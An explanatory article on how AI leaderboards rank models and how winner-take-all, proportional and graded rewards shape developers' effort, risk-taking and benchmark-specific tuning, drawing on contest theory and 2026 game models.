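# Winner-take-all and proportional rewards in AI benchmarks and model competitions

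## How AI systems are ranked, and two ways of rewarding the result

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models compare their products on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The public mostly sees the results as a ranking, such as a leaderboard, which is a public table that lists models in order of score. A high place can bring a developer customers, investors and attention, and these rewards can be divided in different ways. A winner-take-all reward gives the whole prize to the top performer, so a close second gets nothing. A proportional reward splits the prize among entrants according to each one's share of total performance.

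Economists call this kind of competition a contest. Entrants put effort into competing for a prize that depends on how they perform relative to each other. Since at least the early 1980s, economists have modelled contests among lobbyists, firms racing for patents, and employees. In 2026, several research groups applied these models to AI leaderboards.

### From votes to a rank

A model's score on an ordinary benchmark is the same whichever other models are tested. For example, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 65.4% on CursorBench 4.1, a programming test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.1%, and neither score affected the other.

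An arena is a public site that compares models without an answer key. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The best-known site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced it, drew on about 240,000 votes and 50 models. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

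Models on the site meet different opponents, so raw win rates are not comparable. Arena gets round this with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo first published in 1929 and which, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts, Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. Each model i has a single number R_i for its quality, and the chance that model i beats model j is

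P(i beats j) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

The logarithm of the odds equals R_i − R_j, so only the gap between the two numbers matters. Arena's software finds the R values that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them to four-digit scores. Under the usual Elo convention, borrowed from chess, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. On 22 November the top two models scored 1527 and 1520, and under that convention the 7-point gap gives the leader about a 51% chance of winning a vote between them.

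*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the method assumes an unbiased choice of which models to compare, and matchups that link every model to every other, at least indirectly. The method also assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength, so the odds of A beating B and of B beating C determine the odds of A beating C, even if A and C have never been compared.

### One formula for the prizes

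Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, put the main reward rules into a single expression. They wrote it for two players. For any number of entrants, where y_i is the performance of entrant i, it reads

share of entrant i = y_i^r / (y_1^r + y_2^r + … + y_n^r)

The exponent r sets how sharply the prize responds to differences in performance. At r = 1 the shares are proportional. As r grows the best entrant's share approaches the whole prize, and r = infinity is winner-take-all. Two entrants with performances of 52 and 48 would fare like this:

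| r | Share of the entrant at 52 | Share of the entrant at 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 2 | 54% | 46% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 50 | 98% | 2% |
| infinity | 100% | 0% |

A related term, reward steepness, means how much more reward a higher rank receives than the rank below it. In the table, this difference goes from almost nothing to the entire reward, while the performances stay the same.

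The formula can also describe a draw in which each entrant's chance of winning the whole prize equals that entrant's share. At r = 1 this is a lottery contest. Only one entrant wins, but each entrant's expected winnings are the same as under a proportional split. Entrants who care only about expected money therefore face the same problem in both contests, and the equilibrium (a set of choices from which no entrant gains by changing its own choice alone) is the same. In the laboratory, however, Cason and colleagues saw people put more effort into the lottery than into the proportional contest, and the most under winner-take-all.

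Organisers also use values in between. Metaculus, a forecasting site, adds up each forecaster's scores over a tournament and pays a share of the pool proportional to the square of that total, with nothing for a negative total, so r = 2. Until March 2024 the site used a different rule, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* still documents: the share was proportional to the exponential of the score, multiplied by the fraction of the time that the forecaster had a prediction standing. This is also a proportional rule, but how evenly such a rule divides the pool depends on what the shares are proportional to. An exponential turns a lead of 3 points into a payment about 20 times as large, and in some tournaments a single user took more than 90% of the pool. In *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*, Metaculus said this discouraged people who had fallen behind early and gave that as a reason for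 the change.

All of these rules make one entrant's payment depend on the others, whereas a score-based reward pays for an entrant's own score under a fixed rule, whatever its rank. For example, a sponsor might promise $1,000 for every percentage point on a test. If a rival improves, that payment stays the same, but under a proportional split of a fixed pool it would shrink. Metaculus computes scores of both types. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, giving 0 for assigning every outcome the same probability and +100 for a perfect forecast on a yes-or-no question. Its Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's result and everyone else's on the same question, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. Paying by Baseline score would be a score-based reward, but Metaculus tournament prizes depend on Peer scores.

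### A score is not yet a reward

The Bradley–Terry formula is the share formula with exp(R) in place of performance and r = 1. Votes between any two models in an arena therefore split in proportion to exp(R), and a single vote is a lottery with those shares as the probabilities. Raising exp(R) to the power r multiplies every quality gap by r, which makes it possible to check how well the rule describes real voters.

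Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) in effect did so in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using a log of 1.8 million Arena votes. They let the multiplier differ by type of pair, with unrelated models as the reference at 1. Leaving out ties, they found multipliers of 1.12 for models from the same laboratory, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.37 for versions of the same model. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, when 60.3% would be expected from their results against the same other models. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters judge on those. The figures depend on how ties are handled, and the multiplier for versions of the same model drops to 1.21 when every tie is included. Correcting for these differences between pairs barely changed the order of the leaderboard, and for most purposes the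 votes are close enough to proportional.

Rewarding rank can turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in pay. If models A and B meet only each other, and A wins 52% of the votes and B 48%, their quality gap is ln(52/48), or 0.08, which is about 14 points on the Elo scale. A sponsor who divides $1 million in proportion to votes pays $520,000 to A's developer and $480,000 to B's, while a sponsor who rewards only the top-ranked model pays A's developer the full $1 million.

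The two sponsors' rewards differ even more in the incentive to improve than in the payment. If B's developer raises B's win rate from 48% to 49%, the first sponsor pays $10,000 more and the second still pays nothing. If the win rate rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, the first sponsor pays $2,000 more and the second pays the entire $1 million.

That assumes everyone knows the true win rates. In practice the ranking comes from a limited number of votes, so B can finish first by luck. If one vote decided first place, B would take it 48% of the time, exactly as in the lottery contest. With 101 votes B comes out ahead about 34% of the time, with 1,001 votes about 10%, and with 10,001 votes about 3 times in 100,000. More votes therefore have an effect like that of a higher r.

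Real arenas fall somewhere in the middle of this range. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a pair of models on Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes, while a single model has thousands to tens of thousands. When they wrote, the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time.

Arena now gives every model a unique rank and publishes this uncertainty beside it as a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the error margins allow. On 18 November 2026, the first-place model scored 1526 ± 10 and the second-place model 1522 ± 5, and both had a rank spread of 1 to 3. Four days later, Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder ranked third and fourth with the same score, 1512. In its weekly summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology news site IT之家 told readers to treat gaps within the error margin as ties. The story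 by 杨 had a headline about Google's Gemini 4 series sweeping the top three places, but that sweep depended on ranking Gemini 4 Neon above Muse Wonder despite their equal scores.

A rank also doesn't show when a lead is large. In the same week, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on two Arena boards. It led the front-end programming board by 2 points, well within the margin of error, and the agent board, which covers longer multi-step tasks, by more than 8 percentage points. A reward for first place would have been the same in both cases.

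Benchmarks can also combine graded scores with a winner-take-all reward. A test may report results to a tenth of a percent, but if buyers and journalists look only at the top entry, only that entry is rewarded. Rankings can go with proportional rewards too, as at Metaculus, which ranks its forecasters but pays each a share of the prize money.

Two of the 2026 papers make opposite assumptions about an empirical question, how much of the reward for a good AI model goes to first place. Hays and colleagues give a developer credit only for first places, each of which adds a fixed amount to the developer's payoff. They count many leaderboards because developers regularly enter models that have no hope of topping the overall table. A developer may want to lead among models with freely downloadable weights, for example, or among models below a certain price. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence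 in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) have developers maximise their average win rate minus the cost of investment. Under Bradley–Terry voting, the average win rate is an average of proportional shares, so every small improvement earns something and coming second is nearly as good as coming first. Both are modelling choices, and Raman and colleagues call theirs a simplified objective. The choice matters because a developer who gains only from first place has reasons to gamble that a developer rewarded for win rate lacks.

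### Who competes, and what counts as distortion

The competitors in the papers above are developers, the companies or individuals who decide what to build, how to tune it and which versions to submit. They receive the money and the publicity. The models also compete, but a first place on a leaderboard does not change a finished model. Its behaviour depends on the payoffs its developers used in training and on any information in its instructions about the payoffs of the current task.

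Metaculus offered a prize pool of $50,000 for the summer 2026 season of its forecasting-bot tournaments. The competitors are bot makers, many of whom build on language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A bot maker may well take more risk when most of the prize money goes to the top finishers, but the language model inside the bot will do so only if the bot maker mentions the prize in its instructions or if training has made it behave that way.

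Training has its own reward rules. Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores each answer by how much people would like it. According to Bakshi and colleagues, most reward models use the same Bradley–Terry formula as the leaderboard, fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. The parallel is loose, since a reward model rates one answer to one request and an arena rates a model over all requests. Because developers and models are rewarded separately, findings about one do not automatically apply to the other. A laboratory result about human contestants is closer to the developer's situation than to the model's.

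A reward distorts a competition when it encourages effort, risk-taking, reporting or tuning that raises an entrant's rank without improving what the organisers want the ranking to measure. For example, a developer can enter the same model several times. Votes vary by chance, so the best-placed copy may rank higher than a single entry would, even though the model hasn't improved. Another example is tuning a model for one benchmark, which raises its score on that test more than its general ability. Effort that makes models better is not a distortion, even when a steep prize leads developers to spend more than they earn back.

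Whether a higher score is a distortion can depend on what the ranking is for. If a developer trains a model to write in the friendly, neatly formatted style that arena voters like, its higher score correctly reflects which answers people prefer. But the score misleads buyers who read the ranking as a measure of ability. IT之家 prints a warning against that reading with its weekly ranking.

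## Contest theory: how much effort and risk each reward rule calls for

Suppose a sponsor offers a prize of 100 to AI developers, and each developer decides how much to spend competing for it. Assume one unit of money buys one unit of performance, spending is not refunded, and developers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. Each developer should then keep spending until one more unit brings in less than it costs, and the reward rule determines when that happens.

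### Equal entrants

Under a proportional split, a developer who spends x while its rivals together spend Y makes a profit of

100x / (x + Y) − x

One more unit of spending raises the developer's part of the prize by about 100Y / (x + Y)². Setting this equal to 1, the cost of the unit, gives the best reply to Y. If all n entrants are alike, Y = (n − 1)x, and each spends

x = 100(n − 1) / n²

With two entrants, that is 25 each. They split the prize evenly, and each makes a profit of 25. They would also split it evenly if each spent only 1, for a profit of 49, but this isn't an equilibrium, because a developer whose rival spends 1 does best by spending 9, which captures 90% of the prize.

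The equilibrium is the same in the lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980 with spending raised to a power r, as in the share formula. For a prize of 100, each of two equal entrants spends 25r when r is at most 2. At r = 2 they spend 50 each, which together equals the whole prize. At r = 3 the formula would have them spend 75 each, for an expected loss of 25 each. A developer would do better to spend nothing, so this can't be an equilibrium either. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) proved that above r = 2 there is an equilibrium in which entrants choose their spending at random, and that two entrants in equilibrium never spend more than the prize between them on average.

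Winner-take-all is the case where r is infinite. If luck plays no part, economists call it an all-pay auction: the highest spender wins for certain, and the losers pay too. No fixed amount can be an equilibrium here. If two developers both spend 40, either can win outright with 41, and if both have gone up to 100, each would rather have stayed out. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, worked out how entrants should randomise instead. The chance that an entrant spends x or less is

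F(x) = (x / 100)^(1/(n − 1))

With two entrants, this makes every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A developer that spends x against such a rival wins x% of the time, so its expected winnings equal its spending. Every amount in this range therefore gives an expected profit of zero, and neither developer can gain by changing its plan. Each spends 50 on average, for an average total of 100. Hillman and Samet proved that expected total spending equals the prize for any number of entrants.

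| Equal entrants | Proportional: each | Proportional: total | All-pay auction: each, on average | All-pay auction: total, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two rules differ most when there are few competitors. Winner-take-all leads to twice as much spending as proportional rewards between two equal developers, but only 11% more among ten. Spending in the all-pay auction also becomes more uneven as entrants join. With ten entrants, each has a 77% chance of spending less than 10, and the occasional entrant spends far more.

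Total spending falls if there is a minimum outlay, as when nobody can compete without first training a large model. If two developers must spend at least 20 to take part, each stays out 20% of the time, and they spend 96 in total on average. With very many potential entrants, the total falls towards 80. Hillman and Samet showed that risk aversion also lowers total spending, to less than the prize, regardless of the number of entrants. In laboratory contests, however, people mostly spend more than the equilibrium amount.

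Whether heavy spending is good or bad depends on what it buys. Hillman and Samet studied lobbying, which they assume produces nothing of value, so in their analysis society wastes the equivalent of the whole prize when spending totals 100. If developers spend the 100 on making better models, users gain from the losers' work as well as the winner's, but spending it on benchmark-specific tuning is closer to lobbying.

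### Why luck lowers effort

In an all-pay auction, one more unit of spending can turn a certain loss into a certain win. Luck weakens that incentive, because the better performer may lose anyway. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed this for workers competing for a promotion. A worker's output is the sum of effort, μ, and luck. The worker with the higher output gets the larger prize W1 and the other gets W2, whatever the margin. If the two workers are alike, both choose the effort at which

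C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) · g(0)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. The right side is the gap between the prizes times g(0), which measures how likely the two workers' luck is to be close enough for a little more effort to decide the result.

For example, suppose each entrant's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. One more point of effort then raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points, so that effort is worth 2.8 when the prize gap is 100. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the same effort is worth only 1.4. A sponsor could restore the incentive by doubling the gap. Raising both prizes equally would make the contest more attractive to enter but wouldn't make anyone work harder.

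Added luck reduces effort less under proportional sharing than under winner-take-all, because with proportional sharing a small improvement earns something whoever comes out ahead. Cason and colleagues compared the rules for two entrants and a prize of 100, where effort e costs e²/100 and luck multiplies each entrant's effort by a random factor. With factors between 0.5 and 1.5, equilibrium effort is 70.7 under winner-take-all and 34.6 under proportional sharing. With factors between 0 and 2, it falls by 29% to 50.0 under winner-take-all and by 10% to 31.1 under proportional sharing. Winner-take-all still draws more effort at both levels of luck.

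Collecting more votes in an arena reduces the role of luck in the rankings. If developers care mainly about first place, this gives those near the top more reason to work on small improvements.

Lazear and Rosen also show that rank-based pay can work as well as score-based pay. When workers are risk-neutral and employers compete to hire them, the best tournament produces exactly the same effort as paying for each unit of output. Under both, workers stop when the burden of further effort would outweigh the value of what it produces. Rank can also be easier to measure than output, which Lazear and Rosen give as a reason why companies pay salespeople by results but have executives compete for promotion. The same applies to arenas, where voters can say which of two answers is better more easily than they can score either one.

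The equivalence holds only if the gap between the prizes is the right size. An employer who sets it too wide gets too much effort and would lose workers to a rival with a narrower gap. On a public AI leaderboard, nobody sets the gap. It depends on how customers, investors and journalists react, and nothing ensures that their combined reactions produce an efficient one.

### Unequal entrants

Now let one developer be less efficient, so that each unit of effort costs it 2 instead of 1. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, give the equilibrium formulas for entrants with different costs. For a prize of 100 they lead to these results:

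| | Proportional | All-pay auction (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of the stronger developer | 22.2 | 25 |
| Effort of the weaker developer | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| Total effort | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Total if both had a cost of 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Profit of the weaker developer | 11.1 | 0 |

In the all-pay auction, the weaker developer can't profit from effort above 50, because 50 units cost it the full value of the prize. The stronger developer therefore has no reason to go above 50 either, and picks an amount between 0 and 50 at random, averaging 25. The weaker developer stays out half the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range, so it averages 12.5 overall.

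The weaker entrant has little hope of winning and cuts back, so the stronger one can cut back too. Economists call this the discouragement effect. When one developer's costs are double the other's, it reduces effort by a third under proportional sharing and by more than three-fifths under winner-take-all (the all-pay auction), though winner-take-all still draws slightly more effort. Proportional sharing draws more once the weaker developer's costs exceed about 2.41 times the stronger one's. At four times, it draws 20 units and winner-take-all draws 15.6.

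A third competitor adds to the difference between the two rules. In the all-pay auction, only the two strongest entrants make any effort if the rest are clearly weaker. Under proportional sharing, two developers with a cost of 1 and a third with a cost of 1.5 make a total effort of 57.1, of which the third contributes 8.2. But if the third developer's cost is 2 or more, it does best to stay out under proportional sharing too.

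Entrants can also be unequal because they value the prize differently. A developer that values first place at 50 behaves in these contests like one that values it at 100 but has double the costs. Hillman and Riley (1989) used such differences in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* to explain why few groups lobby for any given political favour, and why those that do spend little relative to its value. By the same logic, a leaderboard with one dominant developer may draw little effort from anyone, even if first place is very valuable.

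### One prize or several

Sponsors who rank entrants can also award prizes below first place. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2000) asked which division of a fixed pool produces the most total effort when each entrant knows its own ability but not the others'. They found that the whole pool should go to first place if each further unit of effort costs the same as the one before (linear costs) or less (concave costs). If each further unit costs more (convex costs), two or more prizes may be better.

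If the sponsor moves a little money from first prize to second, the strongest entrants work less, because they were likely to win and winning now pays less. Weaker entrants work harder, because second place is a more realistic hope for them than first. Moldovanu and Sela proved that with linear costs, where each unit of effort is as hard as the last, the loss in effort is always larger than the gain, however ability varies among the entrants. With convex costs, each unit is harder than the last, and the gain can exceed the loss. The strongest entrants are already working so hard that a smaller reward reduces their effort only slightly, while weaker entrants can add effort more easily. A second prize helps exactly when moving the first bit of money to it raises effort averaged over all levels of ability.

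Moldovanu and Sela give an example with three entrants whose cost factors are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With linear costs, splitting the prize pool into two equal prizes reduces expected total effort by about 15% compared with a single prize. When costs rise with the square of effort, the best split is about 63% for first place and 37% for second, but it raises expected total effort by only about 4% over a single prize. In this example, a sponsor who doesn't know which kind of cost applies risks losing more effort by splitting the pool evenly than by keeping a single prize.

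Benchmark costs are plausibly convex, since the last few points on a test are often the hardest to get. There is also a case for several prizes if entrants dislike risk. In *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2017) found that, in contests with many entrants, many prizes that decline gradually with rank bring out the best performance when contestants are risk-averse, which they call the typical case.

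These results don't fully settle the comparison with proportional rewards, because a second prize pays the same to a developer who loses by 1 point as to one who loses by 30, whereas a proportional share depends on the margin. Moldovanu and Sela also assume that the sponsor wants to maximize total effort. They argue that this fits technology prizes meant to increase activity in a whole field, but a sponsor who needs a single excellent model may have a different aim.

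### Why rank pays for variance

Developers also choose how much risk to take. A developer can refine a design that is sure to work or try an untested one that could turn out much better or much worse. Lazear and Rosen left this choice out of their model, noting that the workers in it have no control over how much luck affects their output.

Suppose the best rival model scores 75. A developer can release a model that scores 70 for certain, or one that scores 50 or 80 with equal probability. The risky model has a lower average score, 65.

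| | Safe model (70) | Risky model (50 or 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70 | 65 |
| Chance of the whole prize under winner-take-all | 0% | 50% |
| Average share under proportional sharing | 48.3% | 45.8% |

Under winner-take-all, the developer should gamble, because the safe model always loses and a score of 50 earns no less than a score of 70. Under proportional sharing, falling from 70 to 50 loses 8.3 percentage points of the prize, while rising from 70 to 80 gains only 3.3. Proportional sharing slightly discourages risk even when the average score is the same. A model that scores 60 or 80 with equal odds earns an average share of 48.0%, just below the 48.3% for a certain 70. A reward of a fixed amount per point would pay both the same on average.

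Under reward rules between these two, the bad gamble is worth taking only if the reward rises steeply with performance. If the prize is shared according to the formula with exponent r, the developer does better with the safe model until r reaches about 10. The same incentive to gamble exists wherever only first place counts, and it can lead forecasters in a contest to exaggerate their forecasts.

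Developers should normally take risks when they are behind and play safe when they are ahead. If the developer's safe model scores 78, it is certain to beat the rival's 75, whereas a gamble between 58 and 88 would win only half the time. Developers' choices therefore depend on whether they believe they are ahead. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) shows that two overconfident players can take less risk than two realistic ones, because each wrongly believes it is the favourite and wants to protect its lead.

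Equally matched entrants may both want more risk. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) lets the workers in a Lazear–Rosen tournament choose their risk as well as their effort. In equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort. Each wins half the time anyway, and the more luck matters, the less either gains by working hard, so high risk lets both work less without hurting their chances. Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the worker with the most moderate output, which can sustain low risk and high effort. That would be a strange rule for a leaderboard, but it shows how much of the problem comes from rewarding extreme results.

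### When risk hides the best entrant

Many people use leaderboards to find the best model, and gambling by entrants makes them less reliable for that. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) models a contest in which strong and weak entrants choose only between a safe and a risky option, and effort plays no part. If everyone plays safe, a strong entrant always beats a weak one. A gamble beats any safe result if it succeeds and loses to any safe result if it fails. Strong entrants' gambles succeed more often than weak entrants' gambles.

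Suppose two developers compete, each with a 35% chance of being strong, and a gamble succeeds 30% of the time for a weak developer and 40% for a strong one. A weak developer who plays safe has a 65% chance of facing another weak one and then an even chance of winning, so it wins 32.5% of the time. This is better than the 30% from gambling, so everyone plays safe, and a strong developer wins whenever at least one is present, which happens 58% of the time.

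If each developer's chance of being strong rises to 45%, a weak developer that plays safe has only a 27.5% chance of winning, so it gambles. Strong developers still play safe. The chance that a strong developer wins falls to 55%, even though strong developers are now more common.

Adding competitors can have the same effect. With the original 35% but three developers instead of two, the weak ones gamble and a strong developer wins only 43% of the time. Hvide and Kristiansen proved that more or better entrants can worsen selection, and that a contest between two entrants can even select a strong one more reliably than a contest among infinitely many. This doesn't always happen, because more or better entrants also make it more likely that a strong one takes part. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, similarly found that lax standards and small candidate pools can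 improve selection, because contestants then take fewer risks and the results follow ability more closely.

Excluding a strong entrant can also increase total effort, because it reduces the discouragement effect on weaker entrants. In the all-pay auction above, the developers with costs of 1 and 2 exert a total effort of 37.5 on average. Adding a third developer with costs just above 2 would not change this total. If the sponsor then excluded the strongest developer, the other two would be almost equal, and their total effort would average nearly 50. The sponsor would get more effort but lose the developer with the lowest costs.

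### When the organiser wants risk

Risk-taking sometimes serves the organiser's goals. Suppose ten developers each choose between a certain score of 70 and an even gamble on 50 or 80, when the best existing model scores 75. If all ten play safe, the new models average 70 and none beats the existing one. If all ten gamble independently, the expected average falls to 65, but the chance that at least one model scores 80 is 99.9%. An organiser looking for one breakthrough that everyone can then use should therefore prefer the gambles. Safe models are the better choice if users will rely on many of the models, or can't easily tell a failure from a success before using it.

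*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) gives the example of the Rainhill Trials, which the Liverpool and Manchester railway held in 1829 to find the best locomotive design. The entries included Cycloped, which was fairly predictable because a horse powered it, and Novelty, which might have reached unprecedented power or failed spectacularly. Rocket, a steam locomotive with several recent innovations, won. The railway wanted one good design, so it had little reason to care about the average quality of the entries.

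The same paper has the strongest theoretical result in favour of winner-take-all. In its model, entrants choose their effort and at the same time add any random variation that doesn't change their average output or make output negative. For a wide range of cost functions, including convex ones, giving the whole pool to first place produces the highest expected effort of any division by rank. In many cases it also produces the highest expected top output. If entrants in this model can't choose their risk, winner-take-all produces the least effort when costs are convex.

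This is because entrants in a contest of this kind have to be unpredictable, and gambling achieves that at a lower cost than varying their effort. Suppose an effort of x costs x²/100 and a developer wants an output of either 20 or 80, with equal odds. Varying its effort between 20 and 80 costs 34 on average, while a steady effort of 50 plus a gamble that adds or subtracts 30 costs 25. Once entrants can gamble like this, their expected cost rises linearly with output, and a single prize becomes the best choice.

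Kim and colleagues reach a very different conclusion from Hvide about effort when entrants can choose their risk, probably in large part because of timing. Hvide's workers choose their risk first and their effort afterwards, so taking a lot of risk can lead both of them to work less. Kim and colleagues have entrants choose risk and effort at the same time, and allow many more kinds of gamble. AI developers resemble Hvide's workers because they often commit to a design long before they finish improving it. But high risk can only work as an unspoken agreement to work less if each developer can tell how much risk the other has taken, which is difficult when companies keep their designs secret.

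Even in Kim and colleagues' model, winner-take-all makes output more variable, so an organiser who dislikes variability may do better with several prizes. For an organiser who wants breakthroughs, the problem is that winner-take-all rewards a lucky run of votes as much as an untested design that turns out well, though only the design gives people a better AI model.

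## Game models of developers who can tune to a benchmark

A developer can raise a benchmark score by improving its model in general or by tuning the model to that benchmark, and a customer who sees only the score can't tell how much each contributed. Contest models with a single kind of effort leave out this choice. In 2026, three research groups published game models that treat the choice in different ways, and their results differ on whether steeper rewards worsen the problem.

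### One score for two kinds of work

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in employment in 1991. They showed that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, tying pay more closely to those parts can draw effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test results may drill pupils for the test and neglect whatever it doesn't measure. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed wage.

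Both general improvement and tuning to the benchmark can raise a model's score. Suppose another week of general improvement would add 2 points and another week of tuning would add 3. A developer who cares about the score will tune, whether each point is worth $1,000 or $1 million. A larger reward makes the developer work more weeks but doesn't directly affect the choice between the two kinds of work.

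The mix can still shift, because each kind of work usually adds less as the developer does more of it. Once further tuning adds only 1 point a week, the developer turns to general improvement. Whether steeper rewards lead to better models or only to better-tuned ones depends a lot on how quickly the gains from tuning run out.

### Developers who can only tune

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study developers whose models are finished except for tuning. Each model i has a fixed latent quality, θ_i. Its developer chooses an amount of tuning, e_i, which costs c(e_i), and each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. Quality and tuning together determine the score. First place pays R1, second place R2, and so on down to Rn, so a developer's payoff is

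R_(rank of model i) − c(e_i)

Winner-take-all is the special case in which every reward except R1 is zero. The model does not cover proportional splits, because rewards depend only on rank.

Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about scores:

- With equal tuning, the better model scores higher.
- Tuning has diminishing returns, and the score eventually levels off.
- The higher the target score, the more extra tuning a weaker model needs to match a stronger one, or at least not less.

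They checked these on Qwen2.5, a family of freely downloadable models from Alibaba, using size as a stand-in for quality. The 3-billion-parameter model needed more extra training to match the 7-billion-parameter one at 88% accuracy than at 86%.

From these assumptions they prove that any equilibrium ranks the models correctly. Suppose a weaker model, B, ranked above a stronger one, A. By the third assumption, A's developer could move A past B with no more extra tuning than B's developer needs to keep B ahead. If B's place is worth the tuning it takes, A's developer would gain by taking that place, and if it isn't, B's developer would gain by stopping. Since one of them would gain by changing course, this ranking can't be an equilibrium.

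It also follows that nobody tunes in equilibrium. The developer in last place gets the same reward with or without tuning, so it does none. The next one up is then ahead without tuning, so it does none either, and the same reasoning applies all the way to the top. But zero tuning is an equilibrium only if no developer wants to overtake the model just above its own:

c(e_r) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r for every rank r from 2 to n

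Here e_r is the tuning that the model at rank r needs to get just past the model above it. If the inequality fails at any rank, there is no equilibrium. Jumps of several places don't need a separate condition because, under the assumptions, a long jump costs at least as much as the single steps combined.

Suppose first place pays 100 more than second, tuning costs 1 per unit, and B needs 20 units to match A. B spends 21 and takes the lead, and A spends 2 and takes it back. They keep outbidding each other until B would have to spend more than 100, and then B spends nothing. A then has no reason to spend either, but if A spends nothing, B can take the lead for 21 again.

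This is most likely when models have similar scores, because overtaking a rival then takes little effort. Scores bunch together on old benchmarks where nearly every model gets nearly everything right, and on new ones where every model does badly.

### Large reward gaps start the race

Chen and colleagues describe the effect of reward steepness in two opposite ways. They blame rewards that are too flat when they introduce their analysis, and later write that small reward gaps can rule out an equilibrium. But elsewhere they say an equilibrium fails when the gap between two neighbouring ranks is large relative to the cost of overtaking.

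The second account is correct. The equilibrium disappears when c(e_r) is less than R_(r−1) − R_r, and increasing the reward gap can only make that more likely. If all ranks received the same reward, developers would gain nothing by overtaking, so nobody would tune. The contrary sentences are probably a mistake, perhaps from confusing reward gaps with score gaps. Small score gaps make the race more likely because overtaking then takes less effort.

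With five models and a prize pool of 100, winner-take-all pays first place 100 more than second. Graded rewards of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 use the same pool, but each place pays only 10 more than the one below it. If tuning enough to move up one place costs 15, no developer tunes under the graded rewards, but under winner-take-all the developer in second place tunes to win the 100.

But a graded scheme isn't always safer than winner-take-all. Suppose overtaking the leader would cost 150, but the models in third and fourth place are so close that fourth could pass third for 5. Under winner-take-all, nobody tunes, because first place is worth less than 150 and third earns no more than fourth. Under the graded rewards, the developer in fourth place can spend 5 to gain 10, so nobody tuning is no longer an equilibrium. The safer scheme depends on whether the large gaps in reward fall where the models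 are close together. Winner-take-all does badly when the top two models are nearly equal, as on recent arena leaderboards.

### What happens without a fixed equilibrium

Chen and colleagues write in the abstract of *Leaderboard Incentives* that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, but their proof covers only equilibria in which each developer chooses a fixed amount of tuning. An equilibrium can exist if developers choose the amount at random, as in the all-pay auction.

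Take the two developers above, with B needing 20 units of tuning to draw level, and call the reward gap R. B can't profit from spending more than R, so A could make sure of first place by spending R − 20. In equilibrium, each developer does no tuning with probability 20/R. Otherwise B picks an amount at random between 20 and R, and A picks one between 0 and R − 20. This gives the following results:

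| Reward gap R | Total tuning, on average | Chance that the weaker model ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 5 | 18% |
| 50 | 30 | 42% |
| 100 | 80 | 48% |

A larger gap leads to more tuning and a less accurate ranking. Chen and colleagues find it reassuring that if the competition settles, the ranking is correct, and they see competition that never settles as the main failure. But if developers randomise, the ranking can be wrong nearly half the time, and a customer who checks the leaderboard on a given day may well pick the weaker model.

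### Training every model before the test

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same amount of training on the benchmark's kind of task before scoring it. A developer can still tune in advance, but the evaluator's training gives every model most of the easy gains anyway.

For an illustration they trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on WinoGrande, a benchmark in which a model must work out which noun a sentence's pronoun or blank refers to. One training step used eight examples. They then fitted a curve of this form to each model:

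ln(s / (1 − s)) = α + β · ln(1 + e)

Here, s is the score, rescaled to run from 0 at the model's floor to 1 at its ceiling, and e is the number of steps. The constant α describes how well the model starts, and β describes how much it gains from training. Because e is inside a logarithm, going from 100 steps to 200 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

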